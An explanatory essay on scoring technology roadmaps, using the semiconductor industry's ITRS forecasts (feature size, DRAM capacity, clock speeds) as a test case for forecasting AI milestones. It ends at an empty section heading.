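# Can Milestone Roadmaps Forecast AI Progress as They Once Forecast Chip Scaling?

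## What a technology roadmap is and how to score one

A technology roadmap is a published plan that gives dates for the technical steps an industry or programme expects to need. The best-known example comes from the computer chip industry. The US Semiconductor Industry Association issued national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, and in 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to help produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which ran until 2016. Each edition covered about the next 15 years and set out how small chip features would have to be and what materials and machines that would take. In 2005, 1,288 experts worked on the edition, just over half of them from chipmakers.

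For a long time the industry kept pace with these dates, and sometimes it beat them. In the late 1990s the ITRS working groups found that new generations of chips were arriving at least a year ahead of the 1997 schedule. The engineering society IEEE now publishes a successor to the ITRS, and its *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems* page lists a 2025 update as the latest version. The Belgian research centre imec now dates chip generations as far out as 2038, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

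People have tried to forecast AI by assigning dates to intermediate results since at least 1983, when the US defence department drew up a ten-year plan for machine intelligence. To compare those attempts with the chip roadmaps, we need to know what the chipmakers measured, what kind of statement their dates were, and how to judge whether those dates were right.

### Moore's law, half-pitch and node

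In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of packaging, but beyond some point defects spoil too many chips. The best number was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) projected that the doubling would continue for at least ten years and reach 65,000 components by 1975. Moore based this on a line through five data points (Computer History Museum, *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*). The projection came true, and in 1975 he lowered the expected rate to one doubling every two years.

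Moore's law is the observation that the number of components per chip doubles at a steady interval, but sources disagree on the interval. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) gives 18 months, while ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005) gives 24 months. The later ITRS glossary, which Allan (2010) reproduces, gives a range of 1.5 to 2 years. Over 15 years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every 24 months multiplies it by about 181, so anyone checking whether chips stayed on Moore's law has to choose an interval first.

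Chipmakers got most of their doublings by making everything on the chip smaller. They measured this mainly by the half-pitch, half the distance between repeated lines on a chip. If metal lines 250 nanometres wide run side by side with gaps of 250 nanometres, the pitch is 500 and the half-pitch is 250. If every length then shrinks to 0.7 times its old value, a square feature 250 nanometres on a side becomes one of 175, and its area falls from 62,500 square nanometres to 30,625, or 49% of what it was. Each such shrink therefore roughly doubles the number of features that fit in the same space.

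A technology node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and for decades engineers named each node after its half-pitch. The names later stopped matching the measurement, as processor makers began to shrink the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, faster than the wiring, and companies announced new nodes by their own criteria. The roadmap committee added a clarifying "hp" (half-pitch) label in ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and dropped the term "technology node" two years later, but companies kept using it. The journalist Samuel K. Moore reported in *The Node Is Nonsense* that when Intel moved to its "22-nanometre" node in 2011, the chips had a half-pitch of 40 nanometres and gates 26 nanometres long.

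Scoring a roadmap by node names instead of measured dimensions can give a badly wrong result. The 2001 ITRS table lists a half-pitch of 22 nanometres for 2016, so Intel's 2011 node, which was named 22 nanometres, appears five years early. But the same table lists processor half-pitches of 45 nanometres for 2010 and 32 for 2013, which interpolates to about 40 for 2011. Measured by its actual half-pitch, Intel's chip was almost exactly on schedule.

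### Forecast, target or requirement

A forecast describes what will probably happen, while a target describes what must happen for a goal to be met. People often confuse the two, so *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an OTexts forecasting textbook, opens by distinguishing forecasts, which should be as accurate as the available information allows, from goals, which are what somebody would like to happen and are sometimes set without checking whether they are realistic.

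Two dates for the same step show the difference between a target and a forecast. In 1991 US government and industry representatives met to ask whether American firms could develop a manufacturing process with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, "ahead of current forecasts". The 1992 roadmap gave 2004 for that feature size. According to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*, people in the industry generally thought the technology could be accelerated, but they doubted that the economics justified the earlier date. So if firms missed the 2000 target, they may have decided not to pay for the faster development, even if nobody had misjudged the technology. Someone forecasting a date has to allow for that decision, unlike someone setting a target.

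A dated table can also be a list of requirements derived from an assumed trend. For example, if the number of components is to quadruple every three years until 2010, then the wiring, insulating layers and printing equipment must reach certain values by certain years. The 1994 US roadmap rested on this kind of assumption. Many experts doubted that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years, but Spencer and Seidel report that the participants could not agree on how much it would slow, so the coordinators kept the old rate. The resulting dates were therefore not necessarily the ones the contributors believed.

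A requirement is a condition for the trend to continue, so scoring it fairly means checking whether the trend did continue. If the trend slows and a required material arrives three years late, the date was wrong as a forecast, but the engineers may still have been right that the trend could not continue without the material. If the trend continues without the material, the requirement itself was wrong.

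The ITRS was all of these things at once. The 2005 ITRS says in its foreword that it "predicts the main trends" of the industry over 15 years, and a few pages later that it is "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to show where research should go. The committee gave 2012 as the year factories would start volume production on larger, 450-millimetre silicon wafers, but explained that the date came from an economic model and was there mainly to make the working groups study the change. It also warned readers not to treat entries with no known manufacturable solution (the "red cells") as targets. According to the 2001 ITRS, the headline numbers also served to push the specialist groups from above, because experts who set requirements for their own field tend to be cautious.

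A table like this can also help bring about what it describes. Companies measured themselves against the roadmap, and the 2005 ITRS committee accepted that "self-fulfilling prophecy" was to some extent a valid description. A correct date may therefore show that the contributors understood the technology well, or that hundreds of suppliers read the date and worked to meet it. The second effect is useful to an industry, but an outside forecaster of AI cannot rely on it, since nobody schedules their work around an outsider's dates.

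Some specialists would judge even forecasts by their effects. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, whether or not it was accurate. This standard is sensible for someone paying for forecasts, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made otherwise. Accuracy is a narrower standard, but outsiders can check it.

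### Milestones, parts and hard steps

To check accuracy one needs milestones. A milestone is an intermediate result, defined well enough that one can say whether and when it was reached. The chip roadmaps were good at this. A "year of production" in the ITRS was the year in which a first company shipped more than 10,000 chips a month from production equipment, with a second company following within three months. The wording matters because a new generation of chips does not arrive on one day. Suppliers deliver trial versions of the machines two to three years before production starts, and a factory needs another nine to twelve months to reach full output. With a vague word like "available", two people could differ by three years about the same event and both be right. (Under the ITRS rule Intel's 2011 chip would not settle the date by itself, since a second company had to follow.)

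Decomposition means estimating a whole by estimating its parts and combining them. Suppose a goal requires three steps, each with an 80% chance of being finished by 2030. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three are finished by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. This calculation is a useful correction for anyone who assumes the goal is likely because each step is.

If the goal also needs a fourth step that nobody wrote down, with a 30% chance of success, the true figure is about 15%, and the original calculation was too high by a factor of more than three. Forecasters are most likely to omit a hard step, meaning a necessary step that has no known working method when the forecast is made. They may overlook it entirely or list it with a date that has no basis.

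Decomposition can also make a forecast too pessimistic. If one breakthrough would complete all three steps, their probabilities are not independent and 51% is too low. If the goal can be reached without one of the steps, that step's probability should be left out of the multiplication.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The ITRS tables gave single dates without probabilities, so they are scored by how many years early or late each date was. Many AI forecasters state probabilities, which require a different scoring method.

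Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance each, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

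A hypothetical forecaster gives milestones A, B and C a 90%, 70% and 20% chance, respectively, of arriving by the end of a certain year. Only A arrives by then.

| Milestone | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Someone who leaned the same way as our forecaster but with total confidence, answering 100%, 100% and 0%, would have scored 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% each time. Milestone B accounts for nearly all of our forecaster's penalty and all of the fully confident forecaster's.

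The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gains nothing by shading an estimate up or down.

Three forecasts are far too few to establish calibration. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so the miss on milestone B does not prove overconfidence. Milestones from a single roadmap also tend to slip or speed up together. If twenty AI milestones all depend on the same growth in computing power, they provide far fewer than twenty independent tests of the forecaster's judgement.

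### Three tests for a dated list of steps

Any roadmap or milestone forecast, for chips or for AI, can be scored on whether its dates were right, whether it listed the right steps, and whether it was more accurate than simply continuing the trend. A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another.

How far ahead a date was forecast matters as much as the size of the error. The 2001 ITRS table forecast a half-pitch of 90 nanometres for memory chips in 2004, and industry surveys later confirmed that first production was in that year. But the forecast looked only three years ahead, and suppliers would have been delivering trial machines when it was published or soon after. Correctly forecasting a date 10 or 15 years ahead is much stronger evidence of foresight.

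The steps need to be checked separately from the date, because a programme can meet its date by a route its planners did not foresee. In 1987 and 1988 SEMATECH, the US chipmakers' research consortium, held workshops to plan for 0.35-micrometre features by 1993. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked there, recall that the options for printing such features included X-rays. The planners did not foresee that the existing "I-line" method, which uses ultraviolet light from a mercury lamp, could be stretched to do the job. The industry settled on it only in 1994. Even so, SEMATECH had its own 0.35-micrometre processes by the end of 1993.

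The comparison with the trend is the most demanding of the three. Trend extrapolation, which Moore used in 1965, forecasts a quantity by continuing its past rate of change, without listing the steps behind it. It takes an afternoon, whereas the US chip roadmap cost about $1 million a year in the mid-1990s. The National Research Council cautions that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change. A list of steps ought to justify its cost in those cases, by showing in advance where the trend will become hard to sustain.

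Chip roadmaps set their feature sizes to follow the historical trend, so their timing could hardly be more accurate than an extrapolation of that trend. Any value they added must have come from identifying steps, giving warnings and coordinating work. AI forecasters who instead build up a date from separate steps can produce dates that are more or less accurate than an extrapolation.

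## The 1992 chip roadmap and what had happened by 2007

### From a trade crisis to a 15-year plan

American chipmakers started planning together because they were losing to Japanese companies, which overtook them in market share in the mid-1980s. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the decline as a matter of national security. Fourteen US manufacturers responded by forming SEMATECH (Flamm and Wang, *SEMATECH Revisited*, 2003). The Defense Department agreed to pay half of its $200 million annual budget (Flamm, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, 2009).

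SEMATECH's first roadmaps came out of workshops held from June 1987 to March 1988 and led by about 20 planners from its future member companies. The opening meeting, in Monterey, California, compared American firms with their foreign competitors and chose topics for about 30 more detailed sessions, from lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon) to robotics. The results went into SEMATECH's first five-year plan.

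The next attempt was MicroTech 2000, the 1991 meeting on reaching 0.12-micrometre features by 2000. Its nearly 100 participants worked backwards from a single product, a one-gigabit static memory chip that was to be in early production by 2000. The presidential advisory committee behind the meeting was due to close in 1992, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association to take over the work. The association set up a technology committee under Gordon Moore, by then chairman of Intel.

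Moore's committee widened the question from one chip by one date to what the industry would need for each of the next five generations, up to 2007. In November 1992, about 200 people in 11 working groups spent three days on this in Irving, Texas. Later editions involved more people. Almost 300 attended the 1994 workshop, and the 2001 ITRS lists 839 volunteer experts in 12 fields: 324 from the United States, 222 from Japan, 161 from Taiwan, 68 from Europe and 64 from Korea.

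### How the groups filled in the tables

The coordinators began with a table of overall chip characteristics, such as feature size, bits or logic gates per chip, and chip area, for 1992 and every third year after. They extrapolated feature size and complexity from the historical trend. In 1994 they kept the trend because nobody could agree on how to model a slowdown, and by 2001 they also valued it as a "top-down business incentive" for cautious working groups.

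Each group then worked out what its own technology would have to do for the table to come true. For example, the 1992 table projected that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon would fall from $4.00 to $3.50 by 2007, and the planners allotted 35% of the total to lithography. If that share held, the lithography group needed a way to print features a fifth as wide as those of 1992 for about $1.23 per square centimetre.

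The last step was to reconcile the groups' plans, since the people designing the wiring can only plan for patterns that the lithographers can print. In 1992 the groups circulated drafts before the workshop and marked the points in dispute. At the workshop, they alternated between joint and separate sessions until they agreed or took the question to an open debate. The ITRS later automated some of this. Its groups tied each row of their tables to a "driver" row in the overall table, such as the half-pitch of memory chips. When the committee moved a driver forward by a year, the dependent rows moved with it by default, and the groups then checked whether the result was acceptable.

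This decomposition was unusual because the forecasters assumed the dates for the whole and derived the parts from them, instead of estimating the parts and combining them into a date for the whole. The tables could therefore show what the trend required, but the timing of hundreds of entries depended on one assumption about pace. If that assumption was wrong, all of those entries would be wrong too.

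### The 1992 forecasts against the record

The best evidence on what had happened by 2007 is ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007). Its dates up to 2004 rest on surveys of manufacturers, but its figures for 2007 are targets, and the committee warned that they might be slightly ahead of what the industry was achieving. The table below compares these targets with the 1992 forecasts that Spencer and Seidel reproduce. DRAM is the type of chip that computers use for working memory.

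| Quantity | 1992 forecast for 2007 | Position in 2007 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 100 nm | 65 nm (target); 90 nm confirmed for 2004 | At least three years early |
| DRAM capacity | 16 gigabits | 2 gigabits (target) | One-eighth of the forecast |
| DRAM chip area | 1,000 mm² | 93 mm² (target) | About one-eleventh |
| Logic chip area | 1,250 mm² | About 140 mm² (model, high-volume processors) | About one-ninth |
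| Wafer diameter | 200–400 mm | 300 mm | Within the range |

The wafer forecast was right, but it could hardly have been wrong, because chipmakers were already using 200-millimetre wafers in 1992 and the forecast range extended to 400 millimetres. The next size, 450 millimetres, was still years away in 2007. Ishiuchi (2008), presenting the new edition to the Japanese roadmap committee, expected it between 2012 and 2015.

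On feature size the errors grew with distance. The 1992 table put 350 nanometres in 1995 and 250 in 1998, and the surveys of DRAM makers confirm both years. It put 180 nanometres in 2001, one year too late. For the last two entries we have to interpolate between the surveyed dates, 130 nanometres in 2002 and 90 in 2004, which makes 120 nanometres about a year and a half early and 100 nanometres about three and a half years early. (The 1992 table does not specify which feature it means. DRAM half-pitch is the closest later measure.)

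Simple extrapolation would have come a little closer than the 1992 roadmap. Shrinking the 500 nanometres of 1992 to 0.7 times its size every three years gives about 84 nanometres in 2007. The roadmap's planners assumed a smaller shrink in the final step, from 120 to 100 nanometres, which put their forecast further from the 65 nanometres the industry was aiming for by then.

Memory chips fell short of the 1992 forecast even though features shrank faster than expected. The shortfall in 2007 may have been more than eightfold, since Allan puts DRAM at two gigabits in 2009. The 2007 edition did not expect a 16-gigabit chip in volume production until 2016, nine years later than the 1992 roadmap had forecast.

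The number of bits on a chip depends on the chip's area, the area of a square one feature wide, and how many of those squares each bit takes up, including its share of the wiring and control circuits. The published figures are enough to calculate all three.

| | 1992 forecast for 2007 | 2007 target | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 1,000 mm² | 93 mm² | Divided by 10.8 |
| Feature size | 100 nm | 65 nm | Multiplied by 2.4 |
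| Squares per bit | 5.8 | 10.2 | Divided by 1.8 |

Most of the eightfold error lay in chip area. The 1992 planners expected DRAM chips to grow from 132 square millimetres in 1992 to 1,000 in 2007. But DRAM makers compete on price, so they kept chips small to get more of them from each wafer. They also found fewer clever ways to pack the bits, a source of progress that Gordon Moore had warned in 1975 was nearly exhausted, according to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. Even so, the 2007 target had about a third more bits per square centimetre than the 1992 table implied. The planners had been too cautious about the technology and had misjudged what manufacturers would choose to build with it.

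The logic-chip figure of 140 square millimetres is less certain, because it is inferred from a note in the 2007 edition that the DRAM target was about one-third smaller than the processor model. That model describes processors made in high volume, and large server processors were bigger. But no ordinary chip could come close to the 1992 roadmap's 1,250 square millimetres. A lithography machine exposes one rectangular field of the wafer at a time, and the 2001 ITRS planned its largest memory chips around a field of 572 square millimetres. The logic chip in the 1992 roadmap would have covered more than two such fields.

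The 1992 forecast of 16 gigabits for 2007 missed by a factor of eight, but the same number was on time under the 1994 edition's wording. That edition labelled the row "DRAM/Flash", and flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, did much better than DRAM. The 2007 edition lists a 16-gigabit flash chip for that year, made possible by storing two bits in each cell. Flash mattered little when the planners wrote the forecast. Anyone scoring a milestone needs its exact wording, because a broad label gives the forecaster more ways to be right.

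### From three years to two

The features came early because the industry sped up. Shrinking features to 0.7 times their old size every three years reduces them by about 11% a year, while doing so every two years reduces them by about 16%. Over a 15-year roadmap, the faster pace makes features less than half as wide as the slower pace would.

Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, traces the change to SEMATECH's explicit goal of cutting the interval between chip generations from three years to two. SEMATECH adopted the goal under William Spencer, who took over in the early 1990s. The 1994 roadmap still had the three-year interval. By Flamm's account, the 250-nanometre generation then arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition set a two-year interval for the next generation, at 180 nanometres.

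Later data suggest that the acceleration began later than Flamm has it. In 2001 the ITRS committee also believed that 250 nanometres had arrived in 1997 and 180 in 1999, so it moved the date for 130 nanometres from 2002 to 2001. In 2003 DRAM makers supplied new figures under a stricter rule, which counted a chip as in production only once customers had qualified it for use. These figures put the three generations at 1998, 2000 and 2002. The steps after 1998 still took two years each, but the step from 1995 to 1998 had taken the normal three. Kyu also dates the 250-nanometre generation of processors to January 1998. On this evidence, the 1994 roadmap was right about 250 nanometres, and the committee's original date of 2002 for 130 nanometres was right too.

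According to both the 2001 and the 2007 editions, chipmakers often treated the tables as targets to reach ahead of schedule so they could lead the industry. This quickly made the tables obsolete, so the committee kept moving the dates earlier, and companies then tried to beat the new dates too.

The committee kept predicting that the pace would slow. The 2001 edition acknowledged the two-year cycle but forecast three years between generations from then on. The 2007 edition put DRAM on a three-year cycle from 2004. Flamm reports that people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower cycle, which would have made the enormous investments more profitable, but that these calls had mostly gone unanswered by the time he wrote. A firm that slows down may lose badly if its rivals do not. By 2007 the pace differed by type of chip. The committee had flash memory on a two-year cycle until 2008, processors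 on a two-and-a-half-year cycle until 2010 and DRAM on a three-year cycle, although its latest survey suggested that DRAM was closer to two and a half years.

Revising a forecast every two years did not reliably improve it. Kyu compiled the targets for the area of a single DRAM cell across seven editions. For the year 2013 they run as follows:

| ITRS edition | DRAM cell area given for 2013 (square micrometres) |
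|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | 0.0061 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 |
| 2011 | 0.0031 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 |

If we take the 2013 edition's figure for its own year as the outcome, the forecast made in 2001 was within 15%, while the one made in 2011 was too small by a third. The 2001 forecast may have been lucky, but the experts in 2011 had ten more years of data and still did worse, apparently because they extended a recent burst of progress too far.

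### Did the roadmap fulfil itself?

The 1992 table was not literally a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kyu notes that some critics have described Moore's law that way, and the idea extends naturally to a roadmap built on it. But the table forecast 100-nanometre features in 2007 on chips of 1,250 square millimetres, and the features arrived years early while chips that large did not arrive at all. The industry also did not move to a three-year cycle in 2001, although the committee had forecast that it would.

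A weaker and more plausible claim is that the roadmap made the industry faster than it would otherwise have been, whether or not the dates in its tables were accurate. It could have done this by giving suppliers a shared timetable, which is an inexpensive way to coordinate them. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, masks, chemicals and measuring tools at the same time, so a supplier that finishes two years before the others has spent its money early and has nobody to sell to. Slides in a report by the Japanese roadmap committee (STRJ, 2004) describe how this problem grew as the industry split into specialists. The parts of each new process came from more and more vendors, and only the largest chipmakers tried to coordinate them alone, at high cost and with much of the benefit going to others.

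Spencer and Seidel give one case where the roadmap clearly changed what people did. The 1992 groups concluded that the industry was investing too much in fabrication compared with design, testing and packaging, and in 1993 SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in the neglected areas. Spencer and Seidel also report that many organisations used the roadmap to set their own development and investment priorities.

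Flamm goes further and argues that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded in altering the tempo of innovation", citing chip prices. Adjusted for quality, DRAM prices fell by about 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 53% a year from 1995 to 1999, and the annual decline for processors rose from 40% to 62%. But he estimates that cheaper manufacturing accounted for only about half of the fall in processor prices in the late 1990s, and that the move from a three-year cycle to a two-year one accounted for between a sixth and a third of that half. The faster cycle therefore explains between 8% and 17% of the fall, and the roadmap accounts for at most part of that. The people making this case were also involved with SEMATECH. Spencer ran it, Seidel worked there, and Flamm was one of the government officials behind the policy of opening it to foreign companies.

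Historians of the industry give the roadmap a smaller or different role. *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) treats it as one important element of a broader industrial arrangement. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes it as a competitive tool. In this account, Intel could stay on Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his associates set up the roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of everyone's work, and Intel's dominance grew as a result. If Lécuyer is right, coordination and competition are compatible explanations, because the leading competitor also coordinated the industry's work.

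Sceptics can argue that chipmakers might have moved to a two-year cycle even without the roadmap. The industry had kept to Moore's law for the 25 years before 1992 without a national roadmap. Flamm agrees that competition kept it on pace, because each company assumed its rivals would keep to the schedule and did not dare fall behind. He also accepts that competition intensified worldwide in the 1990s and that faster development was a logical response.

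The other possible explanation for the industry's progress is money. The 2001 ITRS credits that progress to large investments in research, and says the growing size of those investments pushed companies to collaborate. Gargini, writing from Intel in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, likewise thought that any single company would struggle to bear the rising cost. The cost of a chip factory was doubling about every four years, and reached $14 billion by 2015. As Kyu points out, the roadmap came without funding or a plan of execution, and nobody had the job of meeting its milestones. He concludes that cause and effect remain "difficult to demonstrate".

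Suppliers' internal schedules would be the most direct evidence for separating these explanations. The committee moved dates both earlier and later, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with any particular supplier. If makers of measuring equipment, for example, rescheduled their projects after the committee changed the dates in their row of the table, the roadmap was affecting the work. If they had already rescheduled when the new edition came out, the committee was only recording what companies had decided.

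Comparing companies inside and outside the process would also help. SEMATECH admitted only US firms in its early years and turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988. If coordination caused the acceleration, SEMATECH's members should have sped up first, whereas global competition would have sped up everyone at about the same time. But the association gave the 1992 roadmap away free worldwide, so Korean and Japanese engineers could plan around it as easily as Americans could, which makes the comparison less reliable. Controlling for research spending is just as hard, because companies may have spent more to keep up with the roadmap.

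The 450-millimetre wafer comes closer to a natural experiment. The committee's date of 2012 came from an economic model, and the industry had not committed to the change. By 2010, according to Allan, the committee expected only pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016. Publishing a date did not make companies willing to pay for the transition. With feature sizes, each chipmaker already had strong reasons to shrink them and needed to know when everyone else would be ready. The roadmap probably made its difference there, by helping companies coordinate changes they already wanted to make.

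## Why the roadmap's clock-speed forecasts failed

A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock. At a clock speed of one gigahertz (GHz), it takes a billion steps a second. In 2001 the ITRS put that year's fastest on-chip clock at 1.7 GHz and forecast 28.8 GHz for 2016. Chipmakers kept shrinking features throughout that period, but clock speeds stalled at around 5 GHz.

The table compares the 2001 forecast with those in the 2005 ITRS and in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Executive Summary* (2007). The last row lists the fastest chips from IBM, whose server and mainframe processors ran at higher clock speeds than ordinary PC chips.

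| Clock speed in GHz | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| 2005 edition | 9.3 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 39.7 |
| 2007 edition | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Fastest IBM chip released by then | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The 2001 forecast was about 40% too high for 2007, more than twice too high for 2010 and five times too high for 2016.

### Two factors behind the forecast

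Clock speeds had been doubling with every chip generation. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition System Drivers* (2001) splits that doubling into two factors of about 1.4 each. One came from transistors, which switched faster as they shrank. The other came from reducing the number of logic stages a signal has to pass through in each clock cycle, which allows a faster clock. Designers did this by dividing each instruction into more, smaller steps, much as a factory adds stations to an assembly line.

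The group measured a tick in inverter delays, the time an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, takes to drive four others like it. A tick had lasted 32 of these delays at the 180-nanometre node and 26 at 130 nanometres, and the group saw that it could not get much shorter. Circuits cannot produce clean clock pulses less than six to eight delays apart. Each additional step adds one to three delays for storing intermediate results. A processor needs about 14 to 16 delays to fetch data from its nearest memory or add two 64-bit numbers. The group therefore assumed that a tick would shrink to 16 delays and stay there, after which clocks would speed up only as fast as transistors did.

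These two factors are enough to reproduce the forecast. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, a summer-school lecture, Andrew Kahng (2002), who chaired the design group, showed the basic switching delay of a transistor falling from 1.63 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in 2001 to 0.16 in 2016. An inverter delay is about 14 times that figure. At 26 inverter delays per tick, a tick in 2001 takes 26 × 14 × 1.63 = 593 picoseconds, which gives 1.7 GHz. At 16 per tick, a tick in 2016 takes 16 × 14 × 0.16 = 36 picoseconds, which gives 27.9 GHz and matches the published 28.8 apart from rounding. The calculation does not include how much heat the chip gives off.

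In the 2001 edition's table, clock speeds rise by about 21% a year on average. They rise by 32% a year until 2005, while the number of delays per tick is still falling, and by 17% a year after that. The fastest growth is 38%, from 2001 to 2002. Some later accounts say that the edition expected growth of 41% a year, which would double speed every two years, but Kahng labels that rate as the historical trend, which the 2001 edition abandoned.

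Continuing the historical trend from 2001 would have given about 305 GHz in 2016. Splitting the trend into two factors and noticing that one was running out made the forecast much better, although it was still five times too high. The roadmap's 2000 update also included a more pessimistic scenario, "without innovation", which reached 4.8 GHz in 2014 and was very close for that year. But it implied only about 2.1 GHz for 2007, less than half the speed of IBM's chip, so its later accuracy was partly luck.

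### Heat, voltage and leakage

A transistor uses a little energy each time it switches, and that energy turns into heat. The standard formula, which the chip designer Stefan Rusu gives in his slides on reducing power, is

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *P* is the power that goes into switching, *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the wires and transistors hold per volt), *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock speed and *α* is the share of the circuits that switch in each tick.

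In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter, a method engineers now call Dennard scaling. If all lengths and voltages fall to 0.7 times their old values, capacitance does too, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its old value. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so a square centimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before while doing more work.

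The industry had already stopped following this recipe. The ITRS design group reported that each generation had cut voltage only to 0.85 times its previous value while doubling clock speed. At those rates, power per transistor stays the same (0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 1) and the heat from each square centimetre doubles.

Leakage made it hard to lower the voltage faster. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor slows down. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and its leakage current grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Current also leaks through the insulating layer under the gate as that layer thins. Both leaks waste power and heat the chip even when nothing is switching. In the device table that Kahng presented, the threshold for fast processors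 falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016, and leakage rises a thousandfold.

The forecast of 28.8 GHz depended on transistors like these. The 2001 ITRS projected that the supply voltage would fall from 1.1 volts to 0.4 by 2016, while the power allowed for the fastest chips would rise from 130 watts to 288. By the formula, running the clock 17 times as fast at 0.4 volts takes 2.3 times as much switching power, roughly the increase allowed. However, the 2005 edition raised the projected voltage for 2016 to 0.8 volts. At that voltage, the same clock speed would take nine times as much power as in 2001, or nearly 1,200 watts. Even this estimate is too low, because it leaves out leakage and assumes that total capacitance stays constant, although the design group expected the number of transistors to double with each generation.

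The design group foresaw that heat would be a problem. Soon after setting out its clock-speed model, it warned that by the end of the roadmap, processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packaging by a factor of more than 20. But it listed this as a power management challenge and did not mention power in any of its three reasons for slower clocks. Kahng likewise covered the two limits under separate headings on the same slide, "Power knob running out" and "Speed knob running out".

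The group was also right about one of the main remedies, putting several processor cores on a chip. If the work can be divided between them, two cores running at half the speed and half the voltage of one fast core can do as much with a quarter of the switching power. In the 2001 edition, the group expected the number of cores to double with each generation. This would let processors improve without much faster clocks, but the group kept the faster clocks in its tables as well.

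### From 17% a year to 4%

By 2004, cooling was already limiting the speed of commercial chips. Bryant's IBM keynote that August, *Why Hot Chips Are No Longer “COOL”* (2004), described the objective as shipping the highest frequency that a chip's cooling could handle. The change was also visible to people outside the industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* reported that the clock-speed race between Intel and AMD had practically come to a standstill and that Intel's hottest processors were rated at 130 watts.

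The 2005 ITRS nevertheless raised the clock-speed forecast to 39.7 GHz for 2016 and 73 GHz for 2020. It still assumed that transistor speed would grow about 17% a year. But it also assumed that a clock cycle would last only 12 inverter delays from 2007, although the 2001 edition had called 14 to 16 the practical minimum. The shorter cycle accounts for most of the increase in the forecast.

The same edition held the power of the fastest chips at 198 watts from 2008 onwards, which is very hard to reconcile with its clock speeds. It forecast that between 2005 and 2016 clock speed would rise 7.6-fold while voltage fell from 1.1 volts to 0.8. If capacitance stayed the same, switching power would quadruple, from 167 watts to about 670. To stay within 198 watts, designers would have had to cut the capacitance switched in each clock cycle by about 70%, on chips with many times more transistors.

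In 2007 the committee halved its clock-speed figure for that year, from 9.3 GHz to 4.7 GHz, and cut expected growth to 8% a year or less. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, a later review by Kahng, explains that the design group had recognized a limit of 130 watts per chip, set by what the market would accept. Until then, the group's clock-speed model had no limit on total power. Keeping power flat even at 8% growth required assuming that the share of circuits switching in each clock cycle would fall by 5% a year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic".

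The device group had been aiming to improve transistors by 17% a year, both because that was the historical rate and because people had read past clock speeds as requirements for future transistors. This target had pushed the group towards thin insulating layers and high leakage. The clock forecast in turn assumed that transistors would improve by 17% a year, so neither number was an independent check on the other. The design group's lower clock forecast let the device group reduce its own goal to 13%. Between 2009 and 2011, the device group found that even 13% would cause too much leakage. By 2013, Kahng thought 4% a year was the likely assumption for clock-speed growth from then on.

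### Were the numbers only targets?

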